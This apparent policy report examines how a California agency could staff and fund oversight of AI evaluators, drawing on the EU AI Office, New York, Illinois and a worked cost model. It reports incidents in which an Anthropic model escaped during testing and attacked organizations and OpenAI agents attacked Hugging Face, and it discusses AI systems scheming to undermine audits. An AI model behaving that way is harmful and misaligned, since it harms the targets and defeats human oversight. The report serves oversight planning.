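The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. At the end of July 2026 the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Britain thus has more than twice as many technical staff testing frontier models as the EU's safety team has staff in total, although only the EU has a law to enforce.

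The code's drafters expected the strictest duties to apply to only 5 to 15 developers. The safety team could then assign two to eight people to each, which might be enough. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is risky enough to be covered, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that figure within a few years. AB 1 would use the same figure in California, but it would also set a spending threshold for the strictest duties, which would avoid the worst of the problem.

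The European Union recruits much less flexibly than Britain. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs during 2027, if the budget allows. The Commission wanted lawyers, paralegals and people who could test models for dangerous abilities, secure them against theft or audit them against legal requirements. Recruits start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. They must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass a standard multiple-choice test. The citizenship rule excludes Americans who have tested models at frontier developers, and the one-year contracts might deter equally experienced Europeans from leaving permanent jobs.

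The office fills some of the gap with contractors. It offered €9.08 million of work in six lots, five of them on specific dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will spend three years describing how a model might help someone build such a weapon, developing tests, trying to get dangerous help from real models and briefing the Commission on new methods.

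GovOps could copy this arrangement fairly easily, since it already knows how to buy services. A three-year contract also suits rules that need constant revision better than the short-term help the agency used for CalCompute. But conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. SaferAI, a member of FAR.AI's group, also helped organize a public letter urging the Commission to use its new powers firmly. That was not improper, but a developer that received a bad result from the group would cite the letter as a conflict of interest.

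The scientific panel is the office's third source of expertise. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members can't work for a developer or have a contract with one while they serve, and must publish their interests. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to an official evaluation. The working groups that SB 813 requires GovOps to set up have no such power. GovOps could give them a modest version by promising to answer publicly within 30 days whenever they warn that an IVO's methods are out of date.

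### A code with a thousand participants

The AI Act gives developers general duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The code of practice turns those duties into procedures. Developers may comply in other ways, but those that sign the code can expect more trust and fewer demands for information.

The AI Office first planned to draft the code in private but dropped that plan under public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. About 1,000 people attended the opening session in September 2024, more than two-thirds of them academics or individual experts. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes meetings where ten preselected participants spoke and everyone else answered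 polls or sent written comments.

The chairs published three drafts by March 2025. The third drew so much criticism that the process paused while officials consulted the developers, and the final code came out on July 10, about two months after the legal deadline. Critics could fairly object that the developers got extra time with the drafters at the end. Because the code is voluntary, the Commission needed the largest developers to sign it, which gave them a lot of bargaining power. Developers would have the same power over GovOps if it designed the IVO program mainly to attract customers.

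Still, ten months is very fast for a technical document of this quality. The CPPA needed almost five years for its cybersecurity audit rule. The chairs moved quickly partly because they didn't have to answer every comment in writing or satisfy a body like OAL. GovOps would have to do both for a binding rule, but it could ask outside experts to write the first draft in the same way. The CPPA lost much of its time at that stage.

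### What the code asks of outside testers

Under the code, a developer must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. To use the second exemption, it must search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could offer poor terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The developer must justify the omission to the AI Office, which needs someone who can judge whether qualified evaluators were really unavailable.

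Several of the code's provisions address points that GovOps would have to settle in its own rules.

- **Qualifications.** Suitable credentials include a doctorate or equivalent experience, a widely used test of the evaluator's own design, or three years of relevant work.
- **Time and access.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning.
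- **Effort.** Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it.
- **Evidence.** The developer's report to the AI Office includes at least five randomly chosen samples of what went into and came out of each relevant test, and the office can ask for more.

The standard for effort is the most useful of these because it ties the amount of testing to a particular threat. If the threat is a criminal gang with $100,000 and two good programmers, a tester who spent $500 and an afternoon has not done enough. Someone still has to judge what the gang could do, but officials can discuss that with police and security agencies, which know more about criminals than about machine learning.

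The random samples are also easy to copy. An official who reads five exchanges may notice that the model misunderstood the question or that the testing software crashed, neither of which would be obvious from a score.

The provisions on access are less satisfactory. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that the code does not define what "appropriate" access means in practice. This criticism is slightly harsh because the code does list several kinds of access, but the code lets the developer decide which of them a test needs, at least until the AI Office objects.

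After release, developers must also give some outside evaluators free access and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. Developers can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. SB 813 gives IVOs no such protection.

The code leaves the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, to each developer and sets no maximum. The developer defines its limit, explains it, and reports to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The DMV's safety cases for self-driving cars work similarly. A company with a lax limit has to defend it in writing to officials who can compare it with its competitors' limits.

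### New powers and a first case

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or take it off the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can also make a developer's own promises legally binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

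The AI Office's first case followed disclosures in July, when OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The AI Office found the information the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

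Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a plausible defense, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code slightly supports that argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it and it covers risk assessment during development. But the code is a voluntary aid to following the law and can't extend it.

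California legislators can avoid this dispute by writing the law clearly. AB 1 would require developers to assess a model before using it internally, which would make it hard for a company to argue that the state has no authority over its internal testing. GovOps can already ask IVOs to say whether they examined the developer's test environment as well as the model.

Critics mostly doubt that the office has enough staff to use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who counts only about 35 people working on enforcement, told Soares that they should concentrate on the few most capable developers. The code's drafters wanted a safety team of 100 and a separate unit to follow developments at the frontier. They said this was nobody's job because the staff were always meeting urgent deadlines. In response, the Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if safety specialists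 filled all of them, the safety team would have 76 people, well short of 100.

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had been silent about the Hugging Face attack. The complaint was a little unfair, since the office had no enforcement powers until August. A Commission official said the Commission wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Christoph points out that the Commission also opened cases under its law on online platforms within months, but imposed no fines in the first year. Some patience is reasonable in a first case, because a loss in court would weaken later cases.

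### New York's financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as SB 53 does in California. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike SB 53, it creates a rule-writing office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

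State officials argued that this builds on what the department already does, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025). The department has no special knowledge of frontier models, but it has regulated unfamiliar technology before. It began licensing cryptocurrency businesses in 2015 and has required banks and insurers to protect their computer systems since 2017. In 2023 it began requiring independent cybersecurity audits of the largest companies. Its examiners are used to asking powerful firms for documents they are reluctant to share, and its lawyers know how to fine those firms. GovOps's central office has little of that experience.

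According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the new office reports to the head of the department and can adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the act. Alston & Bird adds that the department can set standards for safety, transparency and incident reporting, charge fees, enforce the law and publish a yearly report. The fees let the office grow without asking legislators for general budget money each time. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the office can also accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, which would spare developers from reporting the same event twice in different formats.

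The obvious gap in New York's final law is the lack of an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have required an independent audit of each large developer every year, with a published summary. The office might try to restore audits by regulation, but developers would argue in court that lawmakers had considered and dropped the idea. For now, the state will rely mostly on what developers choose to report about their own tests.

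Because the law is not yet in force, nobody knows whether a financial regulator can recruit people who understand the models. The department's record with cryptocurrency is a mild warning, as several exchanges considered its licensing rules too burdensome and stopped serving New Yorkers in 2015. Frontier developers are less likely to leave such a large market, but a department used to detailed rules may write too many. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that required transparency is a better start than prescriptive rules, which cannot change as fast as AI does. New York's law allows that approach, since its duties are mostly about disclosure and the office can keep its own rules short.

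### Illinois requires the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

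The Legislature set the main terms in the statute, including how often audits take place and what the auditor may see. Unless a state agency adds detail, auditors and developers will have to work out how much evidence is enough and which failures are serious. The first audits will therefore probably be narrow. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The largest developers could easily pay these penalties, so they may worry more about bad publicity.

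*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws similar enough to work as a national standard in practice. The firm's view is mostly right for safety frameworks and incident reports, but the states now differ a great deal on audits.

Illinois's audit requirement will be useful to GovOps whether or not it works well. It takes effect on January 1, 2028, which is also SB 813's deadline for the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs. By the end of that year, several firms will have audited frontier developers under a state law for the first time. If any of those firms apply to become IVOs, GovOps could ask them to submit their audits, with their clients' consent, and have outside specialists read them.

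## The staff, pay and money that GovOps would need

GovOps could have outside specialists read Illinois's audits in a few weeks, but it would need a permanent team to write an audit rule, defend it and revise it every year. California has experience hiring for only about half of the jobs on that team.

| Job | Decisions it informs | Can GovOps borrow, contract or share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scientist | How much testing is enough, what access testers need, whether to believe a result | Contractors can do single reviews, but GovOps needs a few of its own |
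| Security engineer | How auditors handle unreleased models and logs, whether a test environment is sealed | Partly shared with the Department of Technology |
| Biology expert | Whether a test resembles real laboratory work, which skipped tests are serious | Part-time from a university |
| Cyber-risk expert | Which attackers a test should imitate, and how capable they are | Shared with the state cybersecurity center at Cal OES |
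| Audit-standards specialist | Evidence, sampling, independence, the form of reports | Borrowed at first from the state's tax auditors |
| Rulemaking lawyer | Legal authority, clear wording, replies to comments | Borrowed from GovOps's departments |
| Economist | The cost estimate for a major regulation | Contracted, as the CPPA did |
| Enforcement staff | Whether to investigate, suspend an IVO or refer a case | Shared with the Attorney General |

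The evaluation scientists are the hardest staff to do without. A contractor can judge whether one IVO's test for biological risks was sound, but someone at GovOps has to ask the right question and notice if the contractor doesn't answer it. Someone there also has to remember why the rule requires a 20-day testing period when a developer asks, a year later, to cut it to 10.

GovOps's only published estimate for this kind of work is $5 million to $10 million a year for the auditor registry. The money would pay for a website, program administration, software development, data management, complaints and coordinating enforcement, according to the August 2026 Senate analysis that CalMatters reproduces. None of it is for judging tests of AI models. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the California Board of Accountancy also warned that its oversight might overlap with GovOps's and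 that coordinating the two could add costs.

### Pay and hiring

California hires most of its employees into civil service classes with fixed pay ranges, and no class is designed for people who test AI models. The closest are probably Information Technology Specialist III, which pays roughly $110,000 to $150,000 a year, and Research Data Specialist III, which pays up to about $120,000. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many research engineering jobs at base salaries of $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, offered roughly $250,000 to $450,000. The organizations that GovOps is supposed to supervise could therefore outbid it for staff.

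GovOps doesn't have to match the developers' pay. Britain's AI Security Institute built its team with salaries of up to roughly $190,000, helped by fast hiring and early access to new models. GovOps can't offer either yet, so it may need to pay more than Britain does. The state already makes exceptions to its usual pay for scarce skills. Some of its prison doctors earn more than the governor, and the two pension systems inside GovOps can set their own pay for investment chiefs, who earn several times as much as the governor. The Legislature could let an AI office set pay in a similar way for a dozen jobs.

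Hiring into the civil service usually requires an examination, an advertisement, interviews and background checks, which commonly take several months. Creating a new job class takes longer, because the Department of Human Resources and the State Personnel Board are both involved in the decision and unions may want to bargain over it. The department and the board are both part of GovOps, although the board is independent under the state constitution. GovOps is therefore better placed than most agencies to get a new class approved quickly.

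The timing of the state budget is a firmer limit. The governor proposes a budget in January, the Legislature passes it in June, and the fiscal year starts on July 1. Any jobs created in the next budget would therefore open two months after Newsom's May 1, 2027, deadline for the IVO criteria. Unless legislators provide money early, GovOps will have to write the criteria with existing or borrowed staff.

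### Borrowing experts

GovOps could get a chief scientist most quickly through an exempt appointment, in which the governor fills a post outside the civil service without an examination. There are few such posts, and the governor can usually dismiss the people who hold them, so an exempt scientist may find it hard to defend a rule that a new governor dislikes. A scientist hired from a developer would probably also own shares in it. State law would require the scientist to sell the shares or stay out of decisions that affect them, and because there are so few developers, those decisions could be most of the job.

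The University of California has more people with the skills GovOps needs than any state department. GovOps can make an agreement with the university without competitive bidding, and the researchers keep their university salaries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that academics, including graduate students, already have many of the skills an auditor needs and could train in the rest. But developers give some university laboratories grants or free computing, and many students hope to work for developers. GovOps could require researchers to disclose this support and keep them away from cases involving their funders.

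Secondments, in which an employer lends out an employee for a fixed period, work best between public bodies. California agencies can lend each other staff for up to two years, and a federal program allows similar exchanges with federal agencies and universities. For example, GovOps could ask to borrow a scientist from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It should be much more reluctant to accept someone from a developer or an IVO, because that person would be writing rules that apply to an employer they expected to return to.

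Fellowships are cheap and bring in younger scientists. The California Council on Science and Technology places people with doctorates in state government for a year. One rulemaking takes about that long, so a fellow might leave just as the public comments arrived. GovOps would also need to check who funds the fellowships. In 2023, Politico reported that critics of a program placing AI fellows in Congress objected to its main funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

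Advisory panels can find mistakes in a draft rule cheaply. The working groups required by SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know which tests are practical but whose employers benefit from easy ones. They should comment on the criteria but not score the applicants.

Contractors can start sooner than permanent staff, but California restricts contracts for work that its own employees could do, and unions can challenge such contracts before the State Personnel Board. GovOps would have a good defense, since the state employs hardly anyone who tests frontier models. Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, as a firm that helped write the IVO criteria could shape them to suit itself and then apply to become an IVO. GovOps could bar its contractors from applying for two years, but so few firms are capable that barring even one would noticeably reduce the number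 of possible IVOs.

### The supply of evaluators

In a report quoted in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, Newsom's 2025 working group said that "thousands of individuals" were willing to evaluate risks, far more than developers employ or hire. That is believable for some kinds of testing. More than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave at a public event during the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. Such volunteers can find failures that a small professional team would miss. But few of them could design a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, and a developer would not give thousands of strangers an unreleased model without its safeguards.

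Brundage and colleagues see a shortage of talent. They doubt that any single organization knows enough about AI, security, biology and auditing, so they expect large audit firms to team up with specialists. They propose a basic qualification for auditors, with separate endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity. People without the qualification could still do technical work under supervision, which would let newcomers train without being in charge. GovOps could adopt this system in its standards under AB 1405, although accountants would be exempt.

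The fear of lawsuits may reduce the supply of auditors further. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue a small auditor, and so could people harmed by a danger the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. They want limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. The Legislature would have to provide it, and should make sure victims can still sue someone.

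Demand for people who can evaluate AI is growing quickly. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters article, reports that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to independent evaluations and that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint call for them. Illinois's audits, the White House accord and Europe's code of practice all draw on the same people. GovOps could therefore hire scientists away from the IVOs it needs, or designate IVOs that then hire its scientists.

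### How good the audits are now

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found that most testers had only an ordinary user's access. Companies often did not disclose the testers' methods, and sometimes did not name the testers. Most assessments were done only once, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again. Few assessments covered how a company made safety decisions, such as whether a manager could overrule the people who ran the tests. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, which makes their criticism of current evaluations more believable. It may not make their preference for private auditors more believable, because they would benefit from a bigger market.

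The paper describes four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify. The first is the best of current practice. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first audits to reach it. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company.

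An audit rule written now therefore can't guarantee that auditors will catch a developer determined to lie. GovOps could aim for the second level, but the paper calls its levels preliminary sketches. OAL would probably reject a rule that only told auditors to meet "level two", so GovOps's staff would have to turn that level into specific requirements, such as which records the auditor may choose and which employees it may interview without a manager present.

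Depending on the developers also limits what auditors are willing to write. Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in." Evaluators seem to want stricter rules. According to Lost Coast Outpost, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI, whose agents METR was investigating, provided the credits for free. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigation that depends on free credits from its subject could stop if the company withdrew them. If GovOps had paid for the credits, they would have cost almost a tenth of what the Secretary's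 office spends on salaries outside its education-records project.

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. They also want a public-interest body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the PCAOB and able to pay more than the government does. This body might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Private auditing would reduce the number of experts the state needs, but the state would still need some very good ones to supervise the auditors.

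### An illustrative office

The following office is an illustration. Its figures show how the costs fit together and are not a forecast. Suppose the Legislature requires outside audits of frontier models and makes GovOps responsible for the audit rule, on these assumptions:

- Six large frontier developers each release four significant models a year, which makes 24 models.
- Outside auditors do the main testing. The office reviews every audit and repeats the tests on a quarter of the models.
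- Each review takes 40 working days from evaluation scientists and 15 from biology and cyber-risk experts. Each repeat takes the scientists another 100 days.
- One employee has 200 days a year for this work, after leave, training and meetings.
- The office revises the rule once a year.
- Technical staff earn about $265,000 and others about $147,000. Benefits and other employment costs add half, for totals of roughly $400,000 and $220,000.

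The scientists would need 960 days for reviews and 600 for repeat tests. At 200 days per scientist, the total of 1,560 days would require 7.8 scientists, so the office would hire eight. Biology and cyber-risk work would take 360 days, which would require two experts. The other staff numbers are rough judgments.

| Item | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scientists | 8 | $3.20 million |
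| Security engineers | 2 | $0.80 million |
| Biology and cyber-risk experts | 2 | $0.80 million |
| Audit-standards specialists | 2 | $0.44 million |
| Rulemaking lawyers | 2 | $0.44 million |
| Enforcement staff | 2 | $0.44 million |
| Director and administrators | 3 | $0.66 million |
| Computing for six repeat tests | | $2.40 million |
| Economists, universities and other contractors | | $1.50 million |
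| Offices, secure equipment and travel | | $1.30 million |
| Total | 21 | $11.98 million |

If developers covered this through equal fees, each would pay about $2 million. The computing figure allows $400,000 for each repeat, the same as METR's investigation, and that is probably more than an ordinary test would need. The total is well below the tens of millions of dollars a year that the Legislative Analyst's Office expected a full commission to cost, largely because outside auditors would do most of the testing at the developers' expense.

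If each developer released eight models a year instead of four, and nothing else changed, the office would need 16 scientists and four biology and cyber-risk experts, and would repeat 12 tests. It would have 31 staff and cost $18.4 million, or about $3.1 million per developer. Because developers control how often they release models, a fixed budget could become too small within a year.

Higher pay has a smaller effect on the total. Paying the 12 technical employees the same as everyone else would save about $2.2 million, or $360,000 per developer, but would probably leave many of those jobs empty. The example leaves out AB 1's embedded evaluators. Two per developer, at the same pay, would add 12 people and $4.8 million.

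### Fees or the general budget

Fees on developers are the better main source of money. The companies that create the work would pay for it, and the office could grow with the number of models. A flat fee of $2 million would be 2 percent of yearly research spending for a developer just above AB 1's $100 million threshold, but only 0.02 percent for one that spends $10 billion. Basing each developer's fee partly on the number and size of its models would be fairer.

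California's Proposition 26, passed in 2010, treats most state charges as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in both houses of the Legislature. A charge for the reasonable cost of inspections, audits and enforcement can qualify as a fee, but the state must show that each company's share is fairly related to the work it causes or the benefit it receives. The office in the example could probably meet that test if it kept records of staff time. A levy for general research on AI safety would be harder to defend as a fee.

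Relying on six payers is also risky. If two of them merged, or one moved outside the state's jurisdiction, the office could lose a sixth of its income while most of its work remained. A reserve of six months' spending, about $6 million, would give the Legislature time to adjust the fees. The Legislature should also set the fee formula in statute, as Congress did for the PCAOB, so that staff never negotiate with a company over its bill.

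Charging the IVOs instead would be a mistake. Four IVOs would each have to pay $3 million to support the office in the example, which would drive away the small nonprofits the state wants to attract. Earlier versions of SB 813, which CalMatters reproduces, would have let the state recover its reasonable costs from IVOs and applicants.

The general budget avoids this problem with payers and leaves the office less dependent on the industry. According to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the June 2026 agreement balanced the state's main account for two fiscal years and reduced later deficits. Because some deficits remain, an office that opened in July 2027 might have to justify its budget in its second year while schools or health care faced cuts. About three-quarters of Californians said in a 2026 Carnegie survey that the government should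 require testing of advanced AI models, but they may not support paying the salaries of evaluation scientists.

The state could lend GovOps general money to hire staff before the first fees arrive, then collect repayment from those fees. It has done this for new regulators before, including when it legalized recreational cannabis. Legislators could also require developers to provide free computing for official tests of their own models, which would save most of the $2.4 million in the example. A legal duty would be better than a gift like the one METR accepted, because a developer couldn't withdraw it after a bad result.

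### Whether AI could do some of the work

AI tools could help most with reading. If developers sent 3,000 pages of comments on a draft rule, a model could group the objections, find repeats and draft replies for a lawyer to check. But developers can also use AI to write comments, so the office might receive 10,000 pages the next time.

A model could also read every record of a test and flag cases where the software crashed or the tested model misunderstood the question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can, partly so that others can repeat them. In the example, halving the time scientists spend on reviews would cut the number of scientists from eight to six and save $800,000, before the cost of running the tools. The saving is modest because the repeat tests would take as long as before, and GovOps would still need most of the other staff.

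Choosing an AI model as a tool would also raise a conflict of interest. METR investigated OpenAI's agents with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Such a model may be unusually good at interpreting the agents' behavior, but it could also share their faults. Using a competitor's model might require sending OpenAI's confidential logs to Anthropic or Google. GovOps could avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on state-controlled computers, though the best downloadable models are weaker than the leading commercial ones.

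Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors would eventually have to plan for AI systems that scheme to undermine audits, though they thought sophisticated attempts were at least a few months away. An office that relied on AI to read its logs would need people to check a random sample by hand, including logs in which the AI had found nothing wrong.
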